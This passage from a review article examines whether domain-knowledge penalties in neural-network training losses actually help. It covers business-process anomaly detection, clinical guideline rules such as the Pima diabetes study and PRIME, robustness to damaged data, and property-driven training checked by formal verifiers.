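| 50% | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| 75% | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
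| 100% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 33.3 |

The largest gain was 4.0 points, with 20% of the labels. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz penalty improved the score. But small differences in this table mean little, since the score without a penalty fell slightly when the labels increased from 75% to 100%. Stoian and colleagues also picked each model's best epoch (pass through the training data) using the evaluation videos, which tends to make scores too high. They didn't test a generic regulariser or shuffled requirements.

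### Unusual cases in business processes

A newer comparison uses records of business processes, in which each case is a sequence of steps. Gaikwad, van der Aalst and Park (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct these sequences. A sequence that it reconstructs badly counts as an anomaly, so the network tends to raise false alarms about legitimate but rare sequences. To prevent this, they added a Logic Tensor Network penalty with rules such as "if a method is developed, a final decision must follow at some point".

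They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies found). The penalised model did better on seven of eight simulated datasets and two of three real ones. With only ten rare sequences, F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.58 on one simulated dataset and from 0.27 to 0.57 on another. The penalised model did worse on the dataset with the most varied processes. With 100 rare sequences, it scored 0.43 there, compared with 0.52.

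The differences are large, but the two models also trained differently. The ordinary network learned from all the legitimate sequences at once, while the penalised network learned from the common ones first and then trained separately on the rare ones. Gaikwad and colleagues didn't include a network trained in the same two rounds without the rules, which would have shown how much the extra round contributed.

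The gains also don't match the rules' purpose, which was to reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms would raise precision, but nearly all the improvement was in recall. There were only ten rare sequences, so the rules could prevent at most ten false alarms about them, while the researchers had put anomalies into 30% of the 5,000 simulated cases. The gains may instead have come from the second round of training, if it changed the spread of reconstruction errors, which determines the threshold for an alarm. The rules were also only partly a separate source of knowledge, because the software found the candidate rules in the same records before a person selected from them.

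*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) shows that the effect can depend on data quality. Its logic penalty kept rule satisfaction close to perfect even with noisy data. On sepsis records with 40% noise, a small penalty weight raised the similarity between generated and original sequences from 68.1% to 73.8%, while the largest weight lowered it to 55.5%. With 10% noise, every weight lowered the similarity.

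### Random and reversed knowledge

The most striking results with random knowledge come from language models. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, studied five systems that look up facts about the people, places or things in a text and give them to a language model along with the text. They replaced the matching facts with random ones, and in some tests with pure numerical noise. Here are three of the results, as F1 scores in percent:

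| Task | No facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Finding financial terms | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Classifying names by type | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

Across 12 datasets, matching facts were generally no better than random ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't extract useful information from such large and complicated collections of facts, so the facts acted as noise. Noise can still help because it slightly alters the training examples, which makes them harder to memorise. The scores without facts come from earlier papers, so differences in training may also explain part of the gap between scores with and without facts.

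The problem was smaller with simpler knowledge. The content clearly mattered when Fu and colleagues supplied only the general category of each thing, such as "cat" and "animal" for a famous cat. The score on a test of relations between things was 87.3 with the correct categories, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 with none.

These systems put knowledge into the model's input rather than the loss. A model can learn to ignore a useless input, but a penalty affects training whenever its gradient isn't zero, so random rules may well do more harm than random facts. The random control still matters for penalties, because they can also reduce overfitting regardless of the knowledge they encode. Medical facts gave a gain of 1.5 points over no facts, but random facts gave 1.4, so without the control the whole gain would have been attributed to medical knowledge.

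Knowledge in a network's architecture can have the same problem. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models that use known biological pathways (groups of genes that work together), mostly to decide which parts of the network to connect. When they replaced the pathways with random groupings that kept the number of connections the same, three models did significantly better and the other 12 showed no significant difference. They attribute the benefit to having fewer connections, regardless of which ones remain.

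The content of the knowledge did matter in an intensive-care model. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) predicted how patients' vital signs respond to treatment. Their knowledge was 70 statements about the direction of a drug's effect, for example that vasopressors raise blood pressure. They compared the same network without this knowledge, with a penalty, and with a projection inside the model that removes effects in the wrong direction. On patients like those in the training data, however, the knowledge made almost no difference, with an average error between 7.90 and 7.95 for all three versions.

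The differences appeared when the models predicted for patients on much higher or lower doses than those in training. For vasopressors, the penalty reduced the error only from 11.15 to 11.10, while the projection reduced it to 9.42. The team then altered the knowledge in the projection. The table gives the skill score, the fraction by which the model's error was lower than the error from repeating the last measurement.

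| Knowledge in the projection | Skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.053 |
| All 70 statements | 0.198 |
| Half of the statements | 0.152 |
| All, with the drug names shuffled | 0.066 |
| All, with 25% reversed | 0.121 |
| All, with 50% reversed | 0.024 |
| All reversed | −0.058 |
| Directions estimated from patient records | 0.005 |

The model did better with the true statements than with shuffled ones or none, so the improvement came from their content. Knowledge with a quarter of its statements reversed was still better than none, but with half reversed it was worse than none. The directions of effect estimated from patient records failed because doctors give more of a vasopressor when blood pressure is falling, so in the records the drug seems to lower it. Outside knowledge supplied something here that more data of the same kind would not. However, Xu, Konz and colleagues tested the altered knowledge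 only in the projection, so the results don't show what caused the gains from the penalty.

### Weak baselines

Even a carefully designed control is misleading if the rival method is poor. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and related systems. They judged that 60 (79%) of the 76 papers claiming to beat standard numerical methods had used a weak baseline.

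Two mistakes were common. Some papers compared a fast, rough machine-learning solution with a slow, very accurate numerical one, which could also have been faster at lower accuracy. Others compared machine learning with an inefficient numerical method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger numerical methods, the numerical method outperformed machine learning in seven. Only four of the 82 papers reported that machine learning had done worse, which McGreivy and Hakim take as one sign that negative results often go unpublished.

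The review left out physics-informed neural networks because earlier work had already shown that standard methods are far faster at solving equations, so the 79% is not an estimate for knowledge penalties. But the same mistakes are possible in studies of these penalties. If a physics-informed network beats a network trained without the equation, the equation is useful. Showing that a penalty is a good way to use the equation requires a comparison with a standard solver, which has the equation too.

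### Dividing the credit between pieces of knowledge

When a loss contains several knowledge terms, their benefits often overlap, so a term's apparent value depends on which others are already included. Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. They add the pieces of knowledge one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each addition changes accuracy. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders, and the values of all the pieces add up to the total improvement.

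They tested this on MNIST with 100 labels and three pieces of knowledge. One was the exactly-one rule from the semantic loss experiments. The others were hints that told the network, for each unlabelled image, whether its digit was between 0 and 3, or between 0 and 6. Accuracy was 83.7% with no knowledge and 97.8% with all three. The table follows from the accuracies they report for every combination, in percentage points:

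| Knowledge | Gain on its own | Gain when added last | Shapley value | Shapley value with 10% of the 0–6 hints wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one class | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0–3 hints | 8.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 0–6 hints | 12.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The 0–6 hints were the most useful, even when 10% of them were wrong, perhaps because they separate 4 from 9, which can look alike. But both kinds of hint are partial labels, since somebody has to look at each image to provide them. The only general knowledge in the test, the exactly-one rule, added 1.7 of the 14.0 points. On CIFAR-10, with hints about whether each image showed an animal or a mammal, the rule added about 0.8 of 6.5 points.

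The same rule added 3.5 points in Yang and Ren's experiment but 19.9 in the earlier MNIST experiment of Xu and colleagues, which also used 100 labels. Yang and Ren based their training on that experiment but used a slightly different network and set λ to 0.1. The measured gain from a rule therefore depends on the training set-up as well as on the rule itself.

The number of models to train also grows quickly, because each new piece of knowledge doubles the number of combinations. With 20 pieces there are more than a million models, so Yang and Ren propose averaging over a random sample of the orders in which the pieces can be added. The Shapley value also can't be used to tell why a piece of knowledge helps, because a rule that only reduces overfitting gets credit just as a true and informative one does. Including a shuffled rule as another piece would help to separate the two, since any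 credit it got could not come from its content.

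## What happened when clinical guidelines were put into the loss?

Knowledge penalties look well suited to medicine, which has a great deal of written knowledge and often few labelled patients. But professional bodies write guidelines for doctors, so someone has to turn the text into conditions a computer can check before adding them to a loss.

### From guideline to rule

*MedGuideX* (2026) represents each recommendation as a small decision tree that maps a patient's data to an action. Each branch tests a yes-or-no condition, such as "age at least 65" or "eGFR below 30" (eGFR measures how well the kidneys filter blood), and each path ends in an action, such as a referral.

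Many recommendations are harder to translate. According to *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), guidelines commonly combine several findings with qualifiers, alternatives and exclusions. Specialists can also disagree about whether a guideline applies to a patient who formally matches it. The paper's system has assessors from several specialties review each match and keeps the guideline if at least one accepts it.

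Guidelines also go out of date, because updating them requires convening many experts. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), a position paper, notes that doctors routinely have to resolve conflicts between guidelines, newer evidence and their own experience. A fixed rule in a loss can't resolve such conflicts. Oneto and Chicco (2025), in *Eight quick tips for biologically and medically informed machine learning*, warn that outdated knowledge can corrupt a model, and that a dataset may lack the measurement the knowledge refers to.

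### Two rules for diabetes

The clearest test of a guideline in the loss comes from Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*. They used the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which has eight measurements for each of 768 women and records whether each woman received a diabetes diagnosis within five years. Their knowledge base had two rules:

1. If body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126, the patient has diabetes.
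2. If BMI is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100, the patient is healthy.

Sirocchi and colleagues could choose from several conflicting diabetes guidelines, most of them in free text. They chose this one, which was neither the latest nor the most comprehensive, because Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) had already turned it into rules in *Online Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*. They think the choice probably affected their results considerably.

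Translating the guidance into rules also changed its meaning. The guidance describes the first group as at severe risk and the second as less likely to develop diabetes, but the rules give each group a diagnosis. The glucose thresholds also don't suit the data. The usual cut-offs of 126 and 100 milligrams per decilitre are for fasting glucose, but the dataset contains only glucose measured two hours after a sugary drink, for which the usual cut-offs are 200 and 140. The first rule therefore counts a reading of 130 as high, although it is normal for this test.

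The rules covered 35% of the women and were right for about three quarters of those, or 26% of the whole group. Every woman who met the second rule was healthy, so all the errors came from the first, which wrongly predicted diabetes for roughly 70 women.

### The experiment

Sirocchi and colleagues trained a small neural network with two hidden layers. If L is the usual loss for one patient, r the rules' prediction and y the label, their custom loss is

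- (1 + α)L if r = y
- L if r and y differ, or if no rule applies

They set α to 3, so a patient for whom the rule and the label agree counts four times. They describe this weight as arbitrary.

They compared the custom loss with the ordinary one by 10 × 10-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the patients in turn for ten different splits. Here are the averages of the 100 results for each loss:

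| Measure | Ordinary loss | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Recall (share of diabetic women found) | 0.597 | 0.721 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that were right) | 0.690 | 0.632 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.747 |
| Accuracy where the rules are right | 90% | 97% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on diabetic women and the accuracy on healthy women. The changes in recall, precision and balanced accuracy were statistically significant, but the small drop in overall accuracy was not.

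In the dataset, 268 of the 768 women have diabetes. The averages therefore mean that the network trained with the custom loss found about 33 more of them and wrongly flagged about 40 more healthy women. The network did not become more accurate overall, but this may be a good trade for a screening test, where a missed case usually does more harm than a second blood test.

### What the custom loss rewards

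Suppose a woman has a BMI of 32 and a glucose level of 140, and the network predicts a 0.2 probability of diabetes, which contradicts the first rule. The table compares the custom loss with an ordinary knowledge penalty, which treats the rule as a pseudo-label, with λ = 3.

| Her label | Ordinary loss | Custom loss | Loss with a knowledge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.61 | 6.44 | 6.44 |
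| No diabetes | 0.22 | 0.22 | 5.05 |
| Unknown | – | – | 4.83 |

The two methods match only if she has diabetes, in which case the label alone shows that the prediction is poor. If she doesn't, the custom loss adds no penalty for breaking the rule and falls to zero as the predicted probability does, while the knowledge penalty would pull the prediction up to 0.75. If her label is unknown, the custom loss can't use her record.

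The custom loss changes how much each labelled patient counts rather than penalising violations themselves. One advantage over a true penalty is that a rule that is wrong for every patient it covers has no effect on training.

The reweighting in effect moves the threshold for predicting diabetes. Take a group of women who meet the first rule and look identical to the network, and let q be the share who have diabetes. The custom loss is lowest at

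p = 4q / (1 + 3q)

This is above 0.5 whenever q is above 0.2, so the network will predict diabetes for the whole group if more than 20% of them have it, compared with 50% under the ordinary loss. For women who meet the second rule, the threshold rises to 80%. Lowering a threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, even if the network has learned nothing new about who is at risk.

### The same rules after training

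Sirocchi and colleagues also applied the two rules to the output of an ordinary network. Their ensemble uses the rules wherever they apply and the network's prediction otherwise, except that the network overrides the second rule when it gives diabetes a probability of 1. Their output filter discards any prediction that contradicts a rule.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
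|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom loss | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.632 | 0.747 |
| Ensemble | 0.759 | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.738 |
| Output filter | 0.779 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.747 |

Each method had its own ordinary network for comparison, with an accuracy between 0.764 and 0.767 and a recall of about 0.60.

The ensemble shows how much recall the rules can add. It predicts diabetes for every woman who meets the first rule, so it finds every diabetic woman the rules can identify. This raised recall by 0.070, or about 19 more diabetic women found. The custom loss raised it by 0.124, or about 33 more. At least 14 of those women must therefore not have met the first rule. The network most likely found them because the extra weight made it predict diabetes more often in general.

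The filter has the highest accuracy, but it gives no answer for 5.5% of patients, or about 42 women. The accuracies before and after filtering imply that the network was right for roughly 24 of these women and the rules for about 18. The filter therefore raised accuracy by removing difficult cases, not by correcting wrong answers. The ensemble's accuracy fell slightly because the network was right more often than the rules when the two disagreed.

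With random subsets of 200 patients, the ensemble's performance stayed stable, while the network's dropped significantly on every measure. This fits the theory that domain knowledge helps most when labels are scarce. Sirocchi and colleagues didn't report the same test for the custom loss.

### Was the medical knowledge responsible?

The obvious control is ordinary class weighting, which multiplies the loss for every diabetic patient by the same number and uses no medical knowledge. Sirocchi and colleagues used it for their decision trees and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), but not for the neural network. One random forest, trained without any rules, had an accuracy of 0.762, a recall of 0.680, a precision of 0.656 and a balanced accuracy of 0.743, which is close to the custom loss's results, with slightly better accuracy. A random forest is a different kind of model,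 so this result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that class weighting would have worked as well in the network. Lowering the ordinary network's threshold below 0.5 would be an even simpler control.

Sirocchi and colleagues also report that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose from 0.725 to 0.747, but they probably computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. AUC computed that way always equals balanced accuracy, and the two measures match here and for 15 of the 16 models in the study overall. If so, a change of threshold alone could have raised the AUC, and the increase is not evidence that the network became better at ranking patients by risk.

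The rise from 90% to 97% covers only patients for whom the rules are right. It leaves out the roughly 70 women for whom the first rule is wrong, and a lower threshold does the most harm to them. Sirocchi and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that clinicians may reject a model that makes errors a known rule would have prevented, even if the model is more accurate overall. But the ensemble avoided all of those errors and was at least as accurate overall.

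### Risk factors in health records

Other clinical studies do penalise disagreement with medical knowledge. *Risk Prediction on Electronic Health Records with Prior Medical Knowledge* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes PRIME, which predicts heart failure, chronic kidney disease and the lung disease COPD from patients' past diagnoses. PRIME adapts posterior regularisation, which normally requires users to set a limit for each piece of knowledge. Ma and colleagues argue that even experienced doctors could hardly give exact limits for risk factors such as diabetes.

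PRIME replaces the limits with a second, simpler model that uses only known risk factors, such as age, related diseases and how long the patient has had them. The penalty is the KL divergence between this knowledge model's prediction and the network's. If the knowledge model predicts 0.8 and the network predicts 0.4, the divergence is 0.33. PRIME multiplies it by 0.01. If the patient has the disease, the resulting penalty is hundreds of times smaller than the loss from the label.

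The labels also train the knowledge model. Medical sources supply the list of risk factors, and the data determine how much each one counts and whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. For heart failure, the knowledge model gave high blood pressure, coronary artery disease and diabetes the largest weights for predicting that a patient would *not* develop the disease, whereas a fixed guideline would have correctly counted them as raising the risk. Ma and colleagues explain that they had matched healthy patients to sick ones partly on underlying diseases, so these common conditions appeared often in both groups.

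Ma and colleagues tested a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which processes a patient's visits in order. They also tested a version in which the penalty affected only training and a full version that added the knowledge model's prediction to the network's at the end. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Disease and network | No knowledge | Penalty only | Full PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, LSTM | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.913 |
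| Heart failure, CNN | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| COPD, LSTM | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| COPD, CNN | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Kidney disease, LSTM | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Kidney disease, CNN | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

On average, the penalty alone raised the AUC by less than 0.001, while the full version, which also uses the knowledge model at prediction time, raised it by 0.005. Most of the gain came from using the knowledge model at prediction time, as Krishna and colleagues found for rules about film reviews. Combining two models often helps anyway, so this gain may not be due to the medical content. Ma and colleagues averaged ten runs but didn't report how much the runs varied. On kidney disease, the full LSTM version was slightly less accurate than the plain LSTM, which they attribute to not having tuned the penalty weights.

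PRIME also switches the penalty off when none of the listed diseases appears at least three times in a patient's records. This applied to 54% of patients in the heart failure data, 55% in the kidney data and 86% in the COPD data. Ma and colleagues say the method works only for common diseases, because too little is known about the risk factors for rare ones.

### Results of clinical trials

Published trials can supply knowledge about what would have happened to patients under the other treatment, which no patient record contains. SEANN uses published effect sizes for this, while the method in *Estimating the Individual Treatment Effect on Survival Time Based on Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) needs only the direction of an effect. Its network predicts each patient's survival both with and without a treatment.

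Suppose a trial found that a certain kind of patient lives longer with the treatment, and an untreated patient of that kind survived 20 months. Her predicted survival with treatment, ŷ, should be more than 20 months, so the penalty is max(0, 20 − ŷ). For a treated patient who survived 20 months, the predicted survival without treatment should be lower, so the penalty is max(0, ŷ − 20). If the trial found no significant benefit, the two survival times should be equal, and the penalty is |20 − ŷ|. All three penalties directly measure how far a prediction violates the trial's finding, and they apply to predictions that have no label.

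Translating the evidence into a loss penalty again overstates it. A trial that finds an average benefit doesn't show that every patient benefits, and a trial that finds no significant benefit may have been too small to detect one. One study that Zhao and colleagues use as an example of "no benefit" had 143 patients.

The formulas may also contain a mistake. One rule concerns patients with a single tumour of at most two centimetres and no spread, no invasion of blood vessels and no fluid in the abdomen. Zhao and colleagues first require patients to meet all five conditions. In the formula for their main experiment, the number is four, which would exclude the patients the rule describes. This may be a misprint, but the training code would run without an error with either number.

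They tested the method on records of 2,139 HIV patients with simulated survival times, so the true effect of treatment was known. The penalties reduced the error in individual treatment effects from 271.2 to 264.6 (2.4%) and the error in the average effect from 73.2 to 67.4 (8%). But they had generated the data to agree with the knowledge encoded in the penalties, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a trial's conclusion is wrong for some patients.

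They then trained the model on 1,459 real patients with liver cancer, 784 of whom had surgery to remove part of the liver. No one can observe the same patient both with and without surgery, so Zhao and colleagues had no true effects to check the predictions against and didn't set aside a test set. The model predicted little benefit from surgery for tumours under two centimetres and the most benefit for those between five and eight. These predictions agree with the trials, but the penalties had trained the model to produce that agreement.

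### Sepsis and rules about care

The largest reported gain comes from De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*. One of their four datasets, the only clinical one, records the care of hospital patients with sepsis, and the task is to predict whether a patient will enter intensive care. They added six rules for each dataset through a Logic Tensor Network. On sepsis, accuracy was:

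| Training | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Semantic loss | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Logic Tensor Network without the rules | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Logic Tensor Network with the rules | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The third row, a control, shows that the gain came from adding the rules and not from the logical framework around them. In a further comparison, rules that acted directly on the prediction helped most, and turning rules into extra input features helped much less.

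De Santis and colleagues deliberately included cases in the test set where the outcome matched what the rules predicted, along with randomly chosen cases. Matching cases were rare in training, at about 5% for sepsis, so the test measures whether a model can adopt a rule that the data barely support. It doesn't measure how accurate the model would be on the hospital's usual patients, for whom following the same rules might lower accuracy.

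Software extracted many of the rules from the same kind of records, and experts could add more, so the rules weren't purely medical knowledge. De Santis and colleagues also left out methods that enforce the rules after prediction, because these impose the answer instead of shaping what the model learns. The diabetes study shows why that comparison would have been useful. De Santis and colleagues name healthcare as an area for a future case study.

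### Evidence from practice

*Medical informed machine learning* (Leiser, Rank and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 177 papers found in May 2022 and counted 181 uses of medical or other knowledge in machine learning. Only 50 (28%) acted on the learning algorithm, the category that includes loss penalties. Logical rules were uncommon, and only seven of the 181 uses expressed general medical knowledge this way. The review left out work on medical text, so it may have missed some research on written guidelines.

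Few of these methods had come close to clinical use. When Leiser and colleagues recorded what each paper named as remaining work, 59 papers listed further experiments, 13 listed deployment and 10 listed validation with practitioners. None of the penalty studies described above tested its model prospectively, by making predictions for new patients and then following them, or reported using it in care. Newer work on language models has the same gap. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), which rewards a model for following the steps of a guideline, says that clinical use would require prospective validation and that its guidelines come mainly from high-income countries.

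A study of statins, which lower cholesterol, came closer to practice, although it didn't use a loss penalty. In *Optimising the therapeutic response of statins using real‐world evidence and machine learning*, Krentz, Fournier and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to reproduce the British national guideline, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then continued training it on the records of British patients to find cases where departing from the guideline might work better. In the model's results for a sample of 9,675 patients, smaller doses than the guideline recommends had lowered cholesterol more for up to 20%.

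Krentz and colleagues also checked the model on 949 treatment decisions from six clinics in South London, but these too were in the past. Doctors had chosen the doses, so patients on small doses may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. They suggest that smaller doses cause fewer side effects, which makes patients more likely to keep taking the drug, and they call for prospective studies to test this. Two of them own shares in Metadvice, the company where several of them work.

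## Does the penalty make models more robust?

A robust model keeps working when its training data is scarce or faulty, when inputs are unlike any it was trained on, when somebody alters an input to fool it, or when the domain knowledge itself is wrong. A knowledge penalty can help in one of these cases without helping in another. The largest measured gains are against altered inputs, and they depend on searching such inputs for violations of the knowledge during training.

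### Missing, noisy and mislabelled training data

*An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques Against Data Degradation* (Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary network with three networks that have added rules, all trained on deliberately damaged data. The three datasets contain 699 breast cancer examinations, 3,190 gene sequences and 48,842 census records for predicting income. The researchers deleted up to 95% of the training examples, added random noise, or changed up to 90% of the labels, and trained each network 30 times at each level of damage. One of the three methods for adding rules, KILL, adds a knowledge penalty to the loss. Another, KBANN, builds the network out of the rules before training.

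The penalty made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on any dataset, whatever the kind of damage. This is only weak evidence that it has no effect, because each statistical test seems to have pooled all the levels of damage. Accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 80% depending on how many labels were wrong, so a difference of one or two percentage points between methods would not have shown up.

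Rafanelli and colleagues still conclude, from a robustness score they devised, that penalties help networks tolerate wrong labels. For each level of damage, they divide the accuracy after the damage by the accuracy before it and multiply by a measure of how much the data changed. The score is the average of these products. The table gives the penalised network's score divided by the ordinary network's, so a number above 1 means the penalised network scored higher.

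| Dataset | Examples deleted | Noise added | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gene sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Census income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Only the 1.17 stands out, but the score gives the most weight to heavy damage. The census task has two classes, so when 90% of the labels are wrong, a network that learns them well predicts the opposite of the truth. A network that learned less from those labels would score better, whatever its rules were.

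On the gene sequences, KBANN was still nearly 70% accurate with 90% of the labels changed, while the other networks fell to about 20%. But when Rafanelli and colleagues deleted examples from the same dataset, KBANN's accuracy dropped quickly once 60% were gone. The rules identified only one of the three classes well, and too little data remained to make up for that. The penalised network behaved much like the ordinary one in both tests, so the rules helped and harmed it less than they did KBANN.

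The 2023 comparison of logics by Flinkow and colleagues also used some wrong labels. They wanted conditions in which rules would beat learning from data alone, so they kept only 10% of Fashion-MNIST, 50% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of the traffic signs. The rules still rarely improved accuracy. They didn't repeat the training with clean labels, so it's unclear whether the rules reduced the harm from the wrong ones. The best result for damaged data is still SEANN's gain with missing input values, where the knowledge was exact.

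### Inputs unlike the training data

A penalty affects the model only through the inputs where training evaluates the penalty. Suppose the rule is that the output must never fall as x rises, all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model has learned f(x) = x − x²/2. The slope is 1 − x, which is never negative in that range, so the penalty is zero. Above x = 1 the output falls, but this doesn't raise the loss because training evaluates no inputs there.

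Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, found that a training penalty for breaking logical rules also reduced violations on new images from the same source as the training images. For a network that recognises animals, the average violation on test images was 0.375 without the penalty and 0.090 with it. Melacci and colleagues expected larger violations further from the training data.

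In the intensive-care study by Xu, Konz and colleagues, the penalty barely helped on patients whose doses were unlike those in training, but a projection using the same knowledge did help. So the knowledge was useful for these patients, but applying it as a penalty on the training patients gave little of that benefit.

One remedy is to evaluate the penalty over a wider range of inputs, as Dai and colleagues did. The user then has to know in advance which inputs might occur, and the rule has to be true for those inputs. With many input variables, randomly chosen points may also miss the few places where the model breaks the rule.

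### Searching for the worst violation

Property-driven training looks for those places on purpose. It replaces the violation at a training input x with the largest violation in a region around it:

loss = data term + λ × max V(f(x′)), over all x′ in the region

V measures how far an output violates the rule. Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent:

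1. Start from a random point in the region.
2. Compute how the violation changes with each input value, keeping the network's weights fixed.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that increases the violation.
4. If the new point lies outside the region, move it back to the edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then adjust the weights to reduce the violation at the final point.

Suppose a model's output must not exceed 1, and the model computes 2x near the training input x = 0.4. The output at that input is 0.8, so an ordinary penalty there is zero. If the penalty covers the region within 0.15 of the training input, it also applies at x′ = 0.55, where the output reaches 1.1 and exceeds the limit by 0.1.

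*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) lets the user define the region by a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the region doesn't have to surround a training example. One example is a rule for ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. If the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, then "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advice. The conditions on distance and speed set the limits of the region, and any differentiable logic can translate the requirement on the advice into a penalty.

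One experiment on MNIST used the rule that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not change any output by more than 0.05. A search for violations found none for 0.5% of test images with ordinary training and for 92.4% with a DL2 penalty. The DL2 penalty lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%. A penalty based on a fuzzy logic gave about the same search result but lowered accuracy to 86.3%. Satisfying the rule while staying accurate is difficult partly because the easiest way to satisfy it is to give the same output for every image.

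Their second test was a controller for a small gliding drone, which steers by moving its centre of mass. One rule was that the drone must pitch down whenever it is far above its intended path. Another limited how fast the controller's output could change with its inputs. The table shows the DL2 results for all four rules, each used to train a separate controller. The error is a percentage of the controller's output range. Ordinary training gave an error of 3.0%.

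| Rule | No violation found, ordinary | No violation found, DL2 | Error, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 34% | 98% | 5.5% |
| Moderate output when close to the path | 0% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Pitch up when diving fast towards the path | 0% | 95% | 10.2% |
| Output changes slowly | 0% | 72% | 15.4% |

Training with a rule made the controller about two to five times less accurate. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, because the ordinary controller broke the third rule even at every randomly chosen point, which suggests that the rule and the recorded data conflict on what the drone should do. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 test cases. They also all depend on the search, which can miss violations.

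### What a verifier can prove

A formal verifier either proves that no input in the region breaks the rule, finds one that does, or runs out of time. In their 2026 paper on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on networks trained with different logics, with a limit of 30 seconds per question. Even though the networks were very small, verification took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four.

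QLL addresses a weakness in the search for violations. In the example above, DL2's penalty is max(2x′ − 1, 0), which is flat below x′ = 0.5. Five sixths of the region lies below that point, and a search that starts there has no slope to follow. QLL drops the "max" and uses 2x′ − 1, which slopes towards the violation even where the rule holds. The loss is negative there (−0.2 at the training input), and training keeps lowering it after the rule is satisfied, which leaves a safety margin.

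For "A and B", QLL combines the two losses a and b as follows:

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

This is a smooth version of the larger of the two. With p = 1, a = 1 and b = −1, the result is 1.13, and the slope is 0.88 for a and 0.12 for b. Most of the correction therefore goes to the violated part, a, but some still goes to b. However, the formula can overstate a violation by up to (log 2)/p. If both parts hold with a loss of −0.1 and p = 1, the combined loss is 0.59, as if the rule were broken. A larger p reduces this error, but again leaves only one part with a useful gradient.

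The table shows the percentage of test images for which the verifier proved the rule, averaged over five runs. QLL used p = 5, and STL used the corresponding setting.

| Rule | No logic | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit scores above a threshold | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Correct digit scores highest | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Clothing scores above footwear, or the reverse | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
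| No two opposite faces of a die | 12.4 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |

The first rule is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", and STL and QLL translate it the same way. DL2 differs by cutting the loss off at zero, so this row is good evidence that the cut-off does harm. The last row counts against the paper's claim that QLL is consistently best, since STL did about as well. The runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points on the 46.0% for the second rule.

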